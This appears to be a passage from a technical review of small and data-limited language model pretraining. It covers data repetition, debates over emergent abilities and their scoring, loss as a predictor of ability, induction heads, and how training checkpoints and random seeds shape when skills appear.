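When text is scarce, developers can train on it repeatedly, but the model may memorise it and get worse at predicting new text. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) summarises work on web text by Muennighoff and others, who found that the first few repeats are almost as good as new text but later ones add little.

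Stronger *regularisation*, meaning any technique that discourages memorising, makes it worthwhile to repeat the training text more times. One common form is weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at each training step. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied how to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They found that the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual setting.

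They improved the results further with *ensembling*, which averages the next-token probabilities of several models trained separately on the same text:

p(next token) = (1/K) × Σ p(next token | model k)

The models in an ensemble make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging their outputs cancels some of them. But an ensemble of ten models has ten times the parameters of one, so it is no longer a small model in the usual sense. Distillation can avoid this by training a single model to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues also found that a model can improve by learning from an earlier model of the same kind.

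Satheesh and colleagues obtained an ensemble from a single run by saving the model at the end of each of 64 training cycles. They tested this on molecules, DNA and crystals, so their results aren't evidence about language. On 20 million tokens of molecular data, ordinary repetition gave a loss of 0.6095, and the 64 saved models together gave 0.5935, which lowers perplexity by less than 2%. Across their molecular experiments, though, the method matched ordinary models trained on up to 56 times as much distinct data. Once a loss curve has flattened, a huge amount of extra data may lower the loss only slightly, so the gain in ability can be much smaller than "56 times the data" suggests.

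The zero-shot scores of BabyLM's larger GPT-2 baseline and Velasco and Roque's 124-million-parameter model, which are about the same size, give a rough idea of how repeating training data affects language ability. The baseline could be trained on its roughly 200 million tokens up to ten times, while Velasco and Roque's model was trained once on 2 billion tokens of web text.

| Zero-shot test | Guessing | 100 million words, repeated | 2 billion web tokens, once |
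|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 50% | 74.7% | 71.6% |
| BLiMP Supplement | 50% | 65.0% | 62.6% |
| EWoK | 50% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Entity Tracking | 20% | 16.9% | 25.1% |

Training on ten times as much distinct text gave no advantage on grammar or on EWoK. This isn't a controlled test of repetition, because the corpora differ in content and the evaluation programs may differ too. Still, it is evidence against the idea that BabyLM models lack world knowledge simply because they have seen too few different sentences. Models of this size don't seem to gain that knowledge from a few billion tokens of web text either.

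### How ordinary the web text is

Filtering the web for educational pages, as in the FineWeb-Edu corpus that nanochat first used, presumably increases the share of quizzes and school exercises, so the model trains on more text similar to the test questions. This filtering should help most on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA.

Developers also choose training text based on evaluation scores. In March 2026, nanochat switched to ClimbMix, a web-text mixture from Nvidia, and its leaderboard records a model that passed GPT-2's score in 2.02 hours, down from 2.76. The leaderboard ranks models by how soon they reach that score, so a corpus that happens to suit the 22 evaluations will tend to win, even if it contains no test questions. The resulting models are good evidence of how quickly a model can reach a CORE score of 0.26, but weaker evidence of what a model would learn from a typical sample of the web.

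A conversation with one of these models is not a zero-shot test either. Nanochat's chat version, for example, is trained further on conversations after pretraining. Even with this training, the 32-layer model makes many mistakes and often invents facts, according to an older nanochat project description.

Instruction-format text may account for some abilities that seem to come from general pretraining. Ai2's *OlmPool*, a collection of models for studying long texts, comes with a warning that the models are very poor at most tasks because they are early in pretraining and have had little or no instruction-format data. Either reason alone could explain the poor performance. To separate them, researchers could train matched models on the same web corpus, one with its question-and-answer pages and one with those pages replaced by an equal amount of other text, and compare their zero-shot scores.

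## Comparisons across model sizes and the case for and against emergence

The claim that some abilities appear only in large models comes from giving the same test to models of different sizes. Researchers plot each model's score against its number of parameters or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. They count compute in FLOPs (floating-point operations) and usually estimate it as:

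compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

On a graph of performance against model size, an emergent ability appears as a line that stays flat near chance and then rises. Researchers disagree about whether this shape reflects a real change in the models, and their explanations lead to different expectations about small models trained on little text.

### Flat curves and their thresholds

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of these graphs. On a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. The score then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in the model with 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, jumped similarly at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

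Another example is MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and computer science. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion scored well above chance. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that answering questions across so many subjects requires a very large model.

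Some of the thresholds are at small model sizes. In one of the listed cases, fine-tuning models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions began to help at 40 million parameters.

Smaller models have since passed several of the higher thresholds. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues note that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, despite using less compute. A 1.5-billion-parameter model of their own also began to improve on MMLU during a training run of 3 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that run took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs, slightly more than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. The number of parameters needed has therefore fallen much further than the compute needed.

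The model size needed to follow instructions has also fallen. Fine-tuning on instructions at first helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but Wei and colleagues cite later work that achieved similar behaviour with 11 billion. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, to much larger models.

These results are evidence against a fixed minimum model size for these abilities, though Wei and colleagues never claimed there was one. They provide little evidence about limited data, because the smaller models that succeeded were trained on trillions of tokens or had training designed to produce these abilities.

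### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. They start from the observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters, they write:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

The probability that the model gets a single token right is then:

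p = exp(−loss per token)

This also rises smoothly with size. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the probability of a fully correct answer is p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which changes much more evenly. The table shows both for an answer of ten tokens.

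| Probability per token (p) | Whole answer right (p¹⁰) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has removed more than half of its errors but still fails nearly nine times in ten. Most of the visible improvement comes between 0.8 and 0.99 and looks like a sudden new ability.

Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. At p = 0.5, a model would score zero on a 100-item test about nine times out of ten, even though its true accuracy is above zero. A jump can also look sharper than it is when researchers have tested only a few sizes, as with the TinyStories models, which had no widths between 64 and 128.

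The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gets one digit of a sum wrong may well get the next wrong too. They use the formula as an approximation and test whether real models behave roughly as it predicts.

### Tests with continuous scores

Schaeffer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers after two worked examples. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer problems showed the familiar jump as models grew. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with size.

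They also generated many more problems, and on this larger test even the smallest models scored above chance. Wei and colleagues list 175 billion parameters as the threshold for adding four- and five-digit numbers, but a model with 350 million parameters evidently had a little of this ability, although too little to be useful.

A survey of other people's results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, also suggested that apparent emergence depends on the scoring method. Many of the tests can be scored in several ways, but over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier annotation had identified there appeared under just two methods, exact match and multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced an apparently emergent ability by training simple image-compression networks whose error fell smoothly with size, then counting only images with an error below a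 cut-off.

This is strong evidence that scoring explains some of the jumps. The jumps still matter, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved at sizes where the usual scores were flat, but noted that this didn't let anyone predict when the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that real emergence is impossible.

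*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which measures a model's chance of solving each problem finely enough to predict larger models' results from those of smaller ones. However, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

### Why the argument is weaker for multiple choice

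Most of the scores for small models come from comparing the probabilities of a few options, and p^L describes these scores poorly. The two sentences in a minimal pair share most of their tokens, so a long sentence isn't much harder to get right than a short one. The result depends on the margin between the options:

margin = log P(right option) − log P(strongest wrong option)

The model gets an item right if the margin is above zero, however small. The score for a single item therefore jumps from 0 to 1, but the score for a whole test can still rise smoothly because the margins for different items cross zero at different times.

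Suppose that the margins on a two-option test follow a bell curve. Accuracy then depends on the average margin divided by the standard deviation:

| Average margin ÷ standard deviation | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2% | 16% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 84% |

On minimal pairs, accuracy changes fastest near 50%, so a large enough test can detect even a slight preference for the right options. Exact-match scoring, by contrast, hides early improvement. A score of 50% on thousands of minimal pairs is therefore better evidence that a small model lacks an ability than a score of zero on written sums.

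The cut-off can still mislead. The 1,000 pairs in a BLiMP set share a template, so a model may cross zero on most of them at about the same time, producing a jump in accuracy that looks real. A strong bias toward the wrong options can also hide progress. In the table, improving from −2 to −1 raises accuracy by only 14 points and leaves it far below chance. This could affect small models' scores on Entity Tracking, where several consistently prefer wrong answers.

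When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks with the *Brier score* instead of accuracy, its jumps in performance disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model assigns to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better.

Du and colleagues reply that a better (lower) Brier score doesn't always mean greater ability. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Both have only chance accuracy, but moving from the first to the second would look like steady progress. They calculate that on the four tasks Schaeffer and colleagues used, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing, though this depends on their assumption about how the scores were scaled.

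The probability of the right answer has a similar problem. A model that learns to write better English may raise the probabilities of the right and wrong options together, for example from 1% to 5% each. The right answer is then five times as probable, but the model is no better at choosing it. Continuous scores can reveal improvement that doesn't show up in accuracy, but researchers have to check that the improvement is in the ability being tested.

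### Loss as an alternative to size

Du and colleagues argue that abilities depend more on a model's pretraining loss than on its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. The corpus was mostly web pages, with four parts English to one part Chinese. They also trained 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens of the same mixture.

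Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss. A smaller model that had processed more text did about as well as a larger model with the same loss. This held for all 12 tests, which covered reading, common sense, factual knowledge and mathematics. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters mostly fit the pattern, except early in the largest model's training.

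The 12 tests split into two groups.

| Tests | How scores changed as loss fell |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts), HellaSwag (what happens next), RACE (reading), WinoGrande (pronouns), and four Chinese counterparts | Improved from the start |
| MMLU (exams), GSM8K (mathematics word problems), and two Chinese counterparts | Stayed at chance until loss reached about 2.2, then improved |

A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9. Du and colleagues still found the turning point on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart when they measured the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score, counting only Brier scores below 0.75 as improvement. They therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

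This definition explains why a threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. Suppose that all the models train on the same number of tokens, and that loss depends on size as follows:

loss(N) = floor + (N₀/N)^a, where N₀ and a are positive

The floor is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach. If an ability appears when the loss falls below η, the smallest model that has it is:

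N = N₀ × (η − floor)^(−1/a)

The formula has no solution if the floor is above η. In a common version of the loss formula, which Lourie and colleagues also use, less training text means a higher floor. So with too little text, making the model larger can never produce the ability. Du and colleagues' smaller runs are consistent with this: all 28 models stayed close to chance on the four difficult tests.

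All four difficult tests used few-shot prompts, while all four zero-shot tests improved from the start. The prompts can't fully explain this difference, because TriviaQA and RACE also used few-shot prompts but improved early. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests' difficulty, but none of the zero-shot abilities they tested showed a threshold.

### When losses can be compared

Du and colleagues' main result holds only for a fixed corpus, tokenizer and model design. They warn that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable, so a loss of 2.2 can't serve as a general threshold.

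Muckatira and colleagues trained one 165-million-parameter model on simplified text and another on ordinary text. The first had a loss of about 3.0 and the second about 3.4, each measured on the kind of text the model was trained on. The lower loss doesn't mean that the first model is closer to acquiring difficult abilities. Even if researchers tested both models on the same text, the result would depend on which text they chose.

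LittleLearner shows that comparing losses can be very misleading when models are trained on different text. Its largest model had a lower loss on elementary text than its control because of what its training text contained, but it did much worse on advanced mathematics.

Researchers disagree about what else must stay fixed for models with equal loss to have equal abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others in which this held as long as the training data were the same, even with different designs and tokenizers. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) found an exception when it compared a model with 64 wide layers to one with 256 narrow layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tests.

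*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models with similar pretraining loss could perform differently after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and that the model with the higher loss sometimes did better. This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who tested models without fine-tuning, but it limits what we can infer from loss alone. On present evidence, loss predicts performance well within one family of models trained on one corpus, but only roughly elsewhere.

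Poor tuning can also distort comparisons between sizes. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They found no regular relationship between size and loss when they used 4 combinations per size, but found an accurate one with 256. A study that tries only a few combinations may therefore underestimate its smallest models and make an ability look more dependent on size than it is.

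### Giving every model the same preparation

Some models do better on a test because their training text resembled it, even without leaked questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. For example, a developer might add other multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text, or choose web pages because they raise benchmark scores.

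One study compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this, the differences between old and new models essentially disappeared.

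To see what this did to emergence, they fitted a line with a kink in it to the older models' scores:

accuracy = chance + slope × max(0, log compute − threshold)

Before the extra training, the older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 10²² FLOPs, the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the compute used to train Pythia 410M, a model one-seventeenth the size. A straight line also explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%, so the apparent emergence had faded even though the scoring method was unchanged.

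The smaller models seem to have done poorly in large part because they lacked skill with the multiple-choice format. MMLU prompts list four lettered options and ask for a letter, and small models tend to choose A. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the answers themselves, newer models no longer beat older ones, and scores rose more smoothly with compute. Newer models had no advantage on the usual versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, but gained a large one when the researchers rewrote these tests with lettered options.

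*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found a similar effect during training. In checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an Ai2 model, the ability to complete analogies appeared earlier when the model chose between answers than when it had to produce one.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also weaken the idea that loss alone sets the threshold. The practice questions amount to about 30 million tokens, a tiny fraction of pretraining, and probably do little to improve a model's predictions of ordinary text. Yet training on them changed the compute threshold for MMLU by a factor of about 17. Du and colleagues' threshold may therefore apply only to models that haven't practised the format.

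In this study too, the jump on MMLU remained when performance was measured with the Brier score, which supports Du and colleagues against Schaeffer and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

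### Toy models of sudden abilities

Small artificial problems offer a way to study how a smooth overall loss can coexist with sudden gains in particular abilities. In the *quanta* model, proposed by Michaud and others in 2023, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used skills first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version:

loss ≈ Σ pᵢ, summed over the skills not yet learned

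Here pᵢ is how often the text requires skill i. Suppose the frequencies are proportional to 1/i², so the tenth most common skill comes up a hundredth as often as the first. A model with the 10 most common skills has about 5.8% of its original loss left. With 100 skills it has 0.6%, and with 1,000 it has 0.06%. The loss falls smoothly, by about the same factor each time, even though the model acquires each skill abruptly. The thousandth skill accounts for less than a millionth of the original loss, which is too little to notice in the average.

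Researchers have reproduced this pattern in small networks with a task called multitask sparse parity. In each subtask, the network must work out whether an odd number of certain bits are on, and some subtasks come up far more often than others. *Position* (2025), which reviews this work, describes a related model in which a network learns a skill only if the training data include an example of it and the network has room for it. In that model, a larger network can't make up for too little data, nor can more data make up for too small a network.

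*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge in a similar order in different model families. It also cites evidence that sudden improvements are common during training but are not visible in the average loss.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy problem that tests memory for earlier parts of the input. Each sequence consists of points in five-dimensional space, and a hidden rule turns each point into the next. The model receives pieces of several sequences mixed together, with a label before each piece. When a label returns, the model has to continue that label's sequence. It can't learn fixed meanings for the labels because the researchers reassign them in every example.

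Their main model, which had only 2.42 million parameters, learned to predict the second point after a returning label much earlier in training than the first. The model needs the label to predict the first point, but once it has received that point, it can use it to work out which sequence has resumed and predict the second. All-or-nothing scoring can't have created the delay, because the researchers measured squared error, which is continuous. They found a similar gap between the first and second tokens of translations in OLMo checkpoints.

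*Emergence, pretraining loss and associative recall* introduces the same toy problem. It explores whether an ability's appearance depends largely on pretraining loss, and reports at least three separate abilities. *Pretraining with Masked Backstories in a Toy World* adds that models can later get worse at learning from the input as they come to rely on sequences stored in their weights. Lower training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that every ability improves.

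These experiments show that a few million parameters are enough for some kinds of learning from the input. But every training example in the toy problem exercises that skill, whereas ordinary text does so only occasionally. The results are evidence of what small models can learn, but only weak evidence of what they would learn from general text.

Two further studies suggest that training data can change when an ability appears. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repetition in the training data greatly sped up small transformers' learning to concentrate on a few relevant tokens. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary language modelling, with 160-million-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Briefly training the models on artificial data first, such as strings of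 matched brackets, tended to make abilities that depend on the prompt appear sooner. Pattern completion was an exception, and the paper calls for a larger sample.

### What each account predicts for small models

The compute estimates show how far limited-data models are from the MMLU thresholds. The figures for individual models come from the formula at the start of this section.

| Model or threshold | Parameters | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOPs) |
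|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT baseline, 100 million words | 120 million | 1.6 billion | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Velasco and Roque's largest model | 500 million | 2 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Muckatira and colleagues' largest model | 165 million | 22 billion | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| nanochat, 32 layers | 1.9 billion | 38 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| *MMLU threshold with practice questions* | – | – | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Smallest Olmicro model | 275 million | 623 billion | 1 × 10²¹ |
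| little-lm | 3.8 billion | 65 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| *MMLU threshold without practice questions* | – | – | 10²² |

If compute sets the threshold, the models in the first three rows should fail MMLU even after practice, and they would need roughly 30 to 500 times as much compute to score above chance. Their successes on BLiMP and PIQA don't contradict this, because neither test is among the abilities that Wei and colleagues list. Their failure to benefit from worked examples is also consistent with it, since a size threshold for few-shot learning would predict that failure. But Pythia 1B barely benefited either, so those tests can't show where the threshold is.

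If jumps in performance come only from how tests are scored, small models should improve gradually on large tests that compare options, and they mostly do. Velasco and Roque's models trained on ordinary web text scored about 4 points higher on both BLiMP and EWoK at 500 million parameters than at 28 million, with no jump on either test, although the range of sizes is narrow. However, scoring can't explain LittleLearner's failure at advanced mathematics, because controls of the same size did better under the same scoring.

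The loss account predicts that extra text will help only if it lowers the loss. Muckatira and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Ten times as much simplified text hardly changed the scores of their 165-million-parameter model, which may have been close to the lowest loss its size allowed. A proper test would require measuring the loss of both runs on the same text. Most limited-data studies can't confirm or refute the account because they change the corpus, which such a test must keep fixed.

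Test practice explains the results better. BabyLM models often scored at chance when the organisers prompted them with GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, but GPT-BERT averaged 81.5 on GLUE after fine-tuning. The smallest Olmicro model scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions with a tenth of the compute that the older models needed to rise above chance on MMLU, and nearly a third of its training came from later stages that included curated text. But practice has limits. Reinforcement learning on problems from all grades did little to improve LittleLearner's results above grade 5, apparently because the model had learned too little of the underlying mathematics.

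The quanta model correctly predicts that small corpora will leave out rare skills while common ones develop normally, which fits the contrast between grammar and world knowledge in BabyLM. But the version that requires an example of every skill in the training data is too strict. Misra and Mahowald's models chose the right form of "a beautiful five days" 47% of the time after training on text with no such phrases. They evidently learned this skill partly from related ones, which a list of separate skills can't represent.

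## Studies of checkpoints and random seeds

Researchers have tested single models at successive checkpoints to see when they acquire an ability, and have trained the same model many times with different random seeds to see whether it acquires the ability in every run. Comparisons across sizes usually can't show either, because they use one training run per size and include only the finished models.

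All checkpoints of one model have the same size, so any ability that appears partway through training must come from the additional training. Most of these models train on new text at every step, so comparing their checkpoints can't separate the effect of more data from that of more steps. The comparison can show whether a small model that fails early in training needs a larger network or only more training.

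Much of this research uses Pythia because EleutherAI has published checkpoints from throughout training. Each run takes 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total. The 154 checkpoints include the untrained model, ten from the first 512 steps and one at every 1,000th step. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Researchers can therefore compare ten runs per size, each with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches.

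### Induction heads

The best-studied change during training is the formation of *induction heads*. An attention head is a unit that gives each earlier token a weight and passes on information from the tokens with the highest weights. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together:

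1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that the previous token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a position that carries the information "the previous token was 'cat'", and finds "sat".
3. It copies "sat", which raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

This works for any tokens, including random strings that never appeared in the training text, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases. An ordinary model needs at least two layers to do it because the second head uses the output of the first.

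Researchers at Anthropic linked these heads to in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models and measured how much the earlier part of a text helps a model predict the later part:

in-context score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The score was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means perplexity is about a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period in models of every size, except those with one layer. The one-layer models never formed them and never gained much from context.

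Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether one change caused the other. They altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token. One-layer models then learned to use context, and larger models learned to do so earlier. They also removed individual heads from small trained models and found that induction heads accounted for nearly all of the in-context score in attention-only models. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that these heads account for most of the score.

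Their score measures much more than few-shot learning. It also improves when a model predicts that a name will recur, as when their models got better at completing "The Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*. The score was about the same for models of every size, whereas GPT-3's few-shot results improved greatly with size. Induction heads may be necessary for few-shot learning, but they are evidently not enough, since worked examples lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's score on LAMBADA even though it had processed 300 billion tokens.

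### Whether the token threshold is fixed

The BabyLM organisers cited Olsson and colleagues' threshold of 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens to explain why BabyLM models learn so little from prompts. But most of the models in that study had processed the same text in the same order, so their shared threshold might depend on how they were trained.

It does, according to Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of sequences per step (B) and the number of tokens per sequence (C). The point at which induction heads began to form closely followed a simple formula:

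tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, including those for Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. The table lists the formula's predictions for four settings.

| Sequences per step | Tokens per sequence | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
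| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 (Pythia) | 390 | 820 million |

Training with larger batches takes fewer steps but more tokens. These figures mark when the change starts, so they should be somewhat lower than figures for when it finishes, but that can't explain such a wide range.

With the second setting, a next-word model would begin to form induction heads in the first quarter of its first pass through BabyLM's 100-million-word corpus. A shortage of tokens therefore explains the poor few-shot learning of BabyLM models less well than the organisers' figure suggests. Short texts could be a bigger obstacle, since no induction heads formed when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, and the average document in the 2026 BabyLM corpus is about 17 tokens long. A model trained on each document separately might never form induction heads.

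Induction heads also form only if the text repeats itself predictably. Aoyama and colleagues generated text and controlled how often a token recurred and how often it was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the next token was the same at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. When it was the same only 10% of the time, they never formed, however often tokens recurred. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a controlled study with artificial data, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found that three smaller circuits have to form together, which may help explain why the data affect when induction heads form.

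Researchers can lower the threshold by using smaller batches, by changing the architecture as Olsson and colleagues did, or by adding suitable text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that inserting synthetic data at the right stage of training sped up the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. For the largest model, data chosen using the smallest model worked better than data chosen using the largest model itself.

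Forming induction heads after fewer tokens doesn't always produce a better model. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on a fixed total of one billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024 tokens, and got the lowest final loss with 64 sequences per step. Models trained with smaller batches formed induction heads after even fewer tokens but had a higher final loss.

### What small models gain from more text

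Models learn some grammar before the threshold that Olsson and colleagues reported. The Pythia models began to learn gender agreement, one of the categories in BLiMP, between steps 100 and 1,000 (0.2 billion to 2.1 billion tokens). Their answers to multiple-choice questions such as those in ARC-Easy stopped being random at around step 1,000.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of all five sizes still performed at chance on ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and two other tests after training on 300 billion tokens. At every size except 410 million parameters, performance fell at some point between about 20 billion and 200 billion tokens, and it fell most in the smallest models. The researchers attribute this decline to a known problem in which a model's internal representations are too narrow for its vocabulary. A small model's final checkpoint may therefore perform worse than an earlier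 one.

Larger models benefit from more text for longer. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) examined how Pythia models represent words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used the difference between a model's internal representations of the word in the two phrases to predict how related people judged the two uses to be. The study follows one skill at several model sizes, though not with a zero-shot task.

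The 14-million-parameter model explained 15% of the variation in human judgements at the end of training and was already close to that after 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the way through. The 410-million-parameter model kept improving well beyond that point and reached 52%, or 92% of the 12-billion-parameter model's score. Size limited the smallest model on this skill almost from the start, but 410 million parameters provided nearly all the capacity the skill required.

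### The order in which skills appear

If skills appear in the same order in every model, that order could indicate which skills to expect from a model whose training stops early. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested for a shared order with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. One simple task turns "run" into "running", and the composite version turns "run" into "RUNNING". Another composite task translates "hola" into English and then reverses the letters, giving "olleh".

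The researchers tested checkpoints from models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. For each pair of models, they then compared the order in which the tasks reached this threshold, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across 45 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though the models came from different developers and were trained on different text.

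Copying a string came first, followed by changing letter case, producing word forms such as plurals, translation, and finally harder reasoning and most of the composite tasks. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one part, and in three before both. Those three all involved finding a first letter. The composite versions of that task use single words while the simple version uses whole sentences, so the composites may have had easier inputs.

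The agreement depends on how the researchers defined success. When they recorded the point at which a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50. They argue that a weak model can reach that point without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but with the fixed threshold, tasks that a model never mastered counted as tied for last. Some of the agreement therefore reflects which tasks are hard for all the models rather than the order in which the models learned them.

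The study provides only indirect evidence about zero-shot ability in small models. The researchers put worked examples in the prompts, required exact answers, and left out models with fewer than 410 million parameters because they performed poorly. Checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so most BabyLM models would have finished training long before the first checkpoint. The results make it plausible that a model trained on little text will acquire simple skills before combinations of them, but they can't show how far it will get.

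### Runs that either succeed or fail

A skill's place in the order does not show whether a particular run will acquire it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, using 200 seeds at each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores fell into two groups, one low and one high, with few in between.

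As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A few runs succeeded once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, at sizes well below those most runs needed. If the researchers had trained only one model per size, they would probably have set the minimum size for the skill much too high.

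All-or-nothing scoring explains some apparent jumps, but it can't explain the two groups. They remained when the researchers used a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

They found the same split in grammar when they trained models on artificial English sentences and questions that fitted two different rules. A model could learn to form questions by moving either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary verb to the front. Given "The dog that has eaten is sleeping", the right rule produces "Is the dog that has eaten sleeping?" and the wrong one produces "Has the dog that eaten is sleeping?" Most of the 80 runs with six-layer models always applied the right rule, but some always applied the wrong one. Three-layer models scored around 70% and seldom applied either rule consistently.

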